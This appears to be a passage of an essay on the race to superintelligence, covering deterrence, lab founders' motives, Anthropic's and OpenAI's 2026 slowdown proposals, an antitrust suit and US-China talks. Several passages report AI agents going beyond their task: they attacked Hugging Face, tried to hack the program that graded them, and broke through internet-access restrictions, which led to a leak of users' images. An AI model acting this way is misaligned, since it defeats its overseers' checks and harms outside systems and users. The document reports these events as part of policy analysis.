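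Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Their example is that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. This is weak support, because rivals have other reasons not to attack the grid, and a national blackout is at least easy to recognise.

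Speed may be a bigger problem. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect it to take months or years, and that inspections could support earlier warning lines. If Abecassis is right, deterrence would fail when it matters most, because a very sudden jump is also the best way to turn a short lead into dominance.

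### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Sabotage may be too dangerous to threaten credibly. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of attacking it. America could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and hardening its data centres.

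Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for risks that any race to superintelligence would create, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce those risks. That is convincing if states would attack anyway. But a doctrine that encourages governments to prepare attacks and regard them as self-defence might make attacks more common. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the original paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. If they would not otherwise do so, advising them to prepare for it could make it more likely.

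Past cases do not settle how nuclear powers would behave. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Neither China nor Iran had nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States still held back from attacking China. Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable technology project would be much riskier.

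Another objection is that sabotage is too mild a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If success would be worth $10 trillion to a country, and its project has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage, then continuing is worth $1 trillion on average, and the country should continue unless doing so costs more than that.

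Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence may not stop a state determined to go ahead. They say it would still force that state to spend heavily on protection, push it towards less risky methods and expose its intentions.

Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and training spread over many sites could eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence might allow time for cooperation, but they are not sure it is worth the risk of war.

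### Disagreements about facts

Better evidence about the length of leads would not by itself resolve these writers' disagreement. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead because it would leave time for safety, which could make an accident less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect the same lead to provoke sabotage, since a large gap frightens rivals most, so the lead could also make a war more likely.

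The difficulty of alignment has a clearer bearing on whether to race or stop. If six extra months at the right moment would be enough to solve alignment, a country with a two-year lead could do it alone. If it would take ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement or an effective threat could provide the time. If alignment turns out to be easy, the risk of losing control gives little reason to stop, though the risks of war and of concentrated power remain.

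Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese government would make an extraordinary effort once AI revenue and investment soared. Both have soared, but by December 2026 there was no public sign of a state programme on that scale, and Beijing had limited imports of American H200 chips that would have helped its companies. He may have been wrong only about the timing. The evidence supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a Chinese race is not inevitable. It is little help in judging whether American restraint would lead to Chinese restraint, because the United States has not tried it.

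### Disagreements about values

People can accept every probability in Katzke and Futerman's example and still disagree about what to do. In it, the United States faces a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance of a Chinese project if it does not. Suppose the Chinese project would stay under control and bring Chinese dominance. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction should choose to build. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should be indifferent, and anyone who thinks it would be less than half as bad should hold back.

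Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would follow the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times higher. Katzke and Futerman recount that Compton also said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

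It also matters whose lives a government counts. Extinction would kill billions of people in countries that would gain nothing from an American victory, and a government that considers only its own citizens ignores those deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from national self-interest alone, so that their case might persuade even such a government.

Part of the apparent conflict over values is a disagreement about facts. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a society that can correct its mistakes. Katzke and Futerman want to protect the same kind of society. They disagree with him about whether the United States would still be one after a few officials or executives gained control of a superintelligence, and in particular whether Congress and the courts could still overrule those people.

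## What people who foresaw the consequences have done

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers took AGI seriously. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for this century, ahead of an engineered disease. He expected transformative AI and feared it, and he responded by helping to build it. DeepMind was not racing anyone at first, since hardly any other company was trying to build AGI.

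### How foresight added competitors

OpenAI began partly as an answer to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2017 co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

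These emails became public as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence of the founders' motives than a mission statement, because the founders were not writing for the public. Altman had a reason to stress the threat from Google, though, since he wanted the support of Musk, who was rich and already worried about DeepMind.

Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that they hoped a careful company could reduce the danger from the whole industry, because other companies could copy its safety methods and would have to match its good practices to attract staff. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join. He says those companies then become much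 more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That same month he registered xAI, which now competes with the companies he wanted to pause.

Each founder reasoned that someone would build the technology regardless, so it had better be someone careful. Vinge made this argument in 1993, and the founders, who were in a position to act on it, helped make it true. Fear that Google would win led to the creation of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT then made Google hurry. Without OpenAI, others might have built a popular chatbot a little later, and Google's own researchers had invented the design ChatGPT runs on. But the founders clearly increased the number of frontier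 companies, which makes a race more dangerous in most of the formal models.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race and addressed it in the company's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

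In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a safe leader, so the leader could take every precaution without fearing that the company would overtake it by taking fewer.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, looking for a new chief executive, approached Amodei about a merger. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

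OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it can always conclude that it is ahead. The clause also suits a race with one clear leader better than one in which several companies are level. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were speaking of the arrival of AGI. If they believed that their company had got there first, the clause no longer applied to any rival.

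### Calls to slow down before September 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which Musk signed, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped.

In the summer of 2026, the companies themselves began to discuss slowing down. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules. The employees' petition followed in July, and in August OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

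In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. That Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could slow down alongside other labs, though some of them might not agree, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day.

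### What changed Amodei's mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have something to study, because current models can do many of the things that worry them.

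Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should now slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

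He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

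Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

This reasoning fits the models of shared risk, in which delay helps only if safety researchers use the time well. But waiting for better AI models to study has a weakness. By the time Amodei saw the evidence that persuaded him, he estimated that AI might be only months from causing enormous damage, and companies had far more money at stake than in 2023.

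### The waiting period and the delay

Part 2, which Amodei published on November 30, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI and several measures Anthropic had already taken. The table draws on the essay, a newsletter post in *AI* that lists the measures (Parekh, 2026), and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
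|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both training and release | Paused general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access similar to that of employees | Agreed in October to assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator |
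| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build later ones | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set thresholds unless safety and security have kept up | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

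The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. They can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would make research 25% faster, they do in those 14 days what would take 11.2 days with the new model, and so lose 2.8 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, they would lose 7 days in a 14-day wait and 45 in a 90-day wait.

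The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei wants a way to slow it down. It also limits how often a new model can help build the next one. A 14-day wait allows this 26 times a year, far more often than any company manages now, while a 60- to 90-day wait allows it only four to six times.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to slow down almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Even if all progress stopped during the wait offered for each generation, humanity would gain 84 days in total. If each model made research only 25% faster than the last, the gain would be about 17 days.

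Anthropic's delay to its next model is more substantial. The company had planned to begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in November, but postponed it until January at the earliest to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no accident prompted this. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is less than an eighth of one year, the shorter of the periods he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

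Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying pretraining. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and be ready to use its compute for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could ask for Anthropic's records of its chip use in November and December, which would show whether the first reader was right.

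If the delay is genuine, it counts against the view that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier and had a strong reason to please its new shareholders. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as disastrous.

### How the other companies responded

Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei's first essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Their companies then acted quite differently.

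OpenAI has done the most. Besides its pause in August and its own agreements with outside evaluators, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September. OpenAI said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The September pause followed a series of accidents. In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access to reach public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. A company might stop after such accidents even if it had never thought about superintelligence, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence that foresight alone can change a company's pace.

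Altman has taken his staff through three proposals discussed in the industry, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and "as human capabilities grow", as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). He and Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before each step up. They also want a common standard so that careful companies do not fall behind, but they did not explain who would enforce it.

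Google and SpaceXAI have responded mostly with statements. Both signed the White House accord on safety in September, but neither is publicly known to have delayed training a model to slow frontier development. They may have made internal decisions that haven't been reported. For now, Google and SpaceXAI can benefit from the delay that the other two of the four companies have accepted.

### The antitrust suit

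Six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that each slow down for their own reasons don't break it. But if they agree to delay better models, their customers get a worse product than competition would have given them. Good intentions may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

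Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and propose a way to structure the talks in the meantime.

The law allows a company to admit evaluators, delay its own model or ask Congress for regulation. It is legally risky for a company to agree with other companies on how fast to go, though in the models of a race such an agreement achieves far more than restraint by one company. Legislation would remove that risk, because companies that obey the same legally required waiting period are not conspiring. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

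### The fear of losing to China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's view in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His objection is weak against what Anthropic has done so far, because a six-week delay would use up only part of the American lead of roughly four to eight months. It is stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei would like. That is longer than the lead, so the United States would fall behind unless China also slowed down.

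Amodei shares much of Bessent's fear. He rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies can slow down and still stay ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei would have to show, for instance, how a small lead in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

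Seeking China's cooperation is in tension with trying to keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. The United States could then bargain with a controlled supply of chips, whereas Amodei would keep export controls firm throughout.

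### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in May 2026. They discussed it again in September, when Trump received Xi Jinping on a state visit, and agreed to begin a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

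By October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A government can take that position and still agree to exchange warnings about accidents, since such warnings don't limit how fast either side develops AI. Joint safety work would require more, such as sharing methods or letting the other side inspect a laboratory.

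Amodei praised the incident channel in his November essay, and *Qiushi* published its call for international cooperation the same month. By early December the two governments had announced no joint safety research and no limit on the speed of development.

### Measuring what a rival is doing

Even willing competitors need something to measure so they can check whether the others are keeping an agreement. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models, as quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

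Pachocki's threshold is hard to apply across models because they divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total error of 1,040 units. One divides the text into 1,300 tokens, for an average error of 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 1,600, for an average of 0.65. Only the second appears to have passed the threshold, although neither model is better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

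Dividing the error by the number of words would solve this part of the problem. But OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the result. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses much of what models gain from reasoning at length. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki published the figures even though they show competitors where OpenAI stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Publishing them could reduce suspicion, but it could also spur on a rival that learns it is close behind.

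A waiting period is even harder to verify, because outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could check the company's internal records. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement with each other, and satellite photographs of data centres cannot replace one.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

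- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The controls should cover biological, chemical and hacking dangers, including models that unintentionally break into other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

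The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements, and includes no waiting period or limit on capability. Trump described it as only "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In Gan's model, audits that leave companies free to choose their speed do not slow a race.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law one day.

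### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that Amodei's plan serves his company. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. He adds that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way. He objects that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would leave its rivals to bear the cost of catching up. He compares the embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

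Whether the leader gains from a slowdown depends on its design. Rules with a high fixed cost favour companies that already comply, and tighter chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. A ceiling on capability helps followers instead. If the leader is three months ahead and everyone has to stop at the same level for a year, the follower catches up after three months. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also restricts the leader first. Amodei proposes measures of both kinds, and Anthropic has given up six weeks without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. The charge is therefore more convincing against his proposals on audits and exports than against the speed limit.

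Häggström makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is sacrificing too little. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its rivals do, and he supports a campaign called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic should sacrifice more. He argues that it is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top, that this draws others into both races, and that it could set an example from second place.

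A reader of StanislavKrym's post used a numerical example to defend Anthropic's continuing to compete. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If Anthropic stops, that falls to 60%, unless its departure shocks the other companies into being more careful. Stopping would be the better choice only if that extra care raised the chance above 70%.

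The first number is Anthropic's opinion of itself, and OpenAI's founders had a similar opinion of themselves when they set out to beat Google. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic does not make its rivals hurry, although Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field. Amodei has said he will extend the delay in January if the company's safety and security are not yet good enough. A competitor may have trained a better model by then, so his decision will provide some evidence of what Anthropic does when it has more to lose by being cautious.
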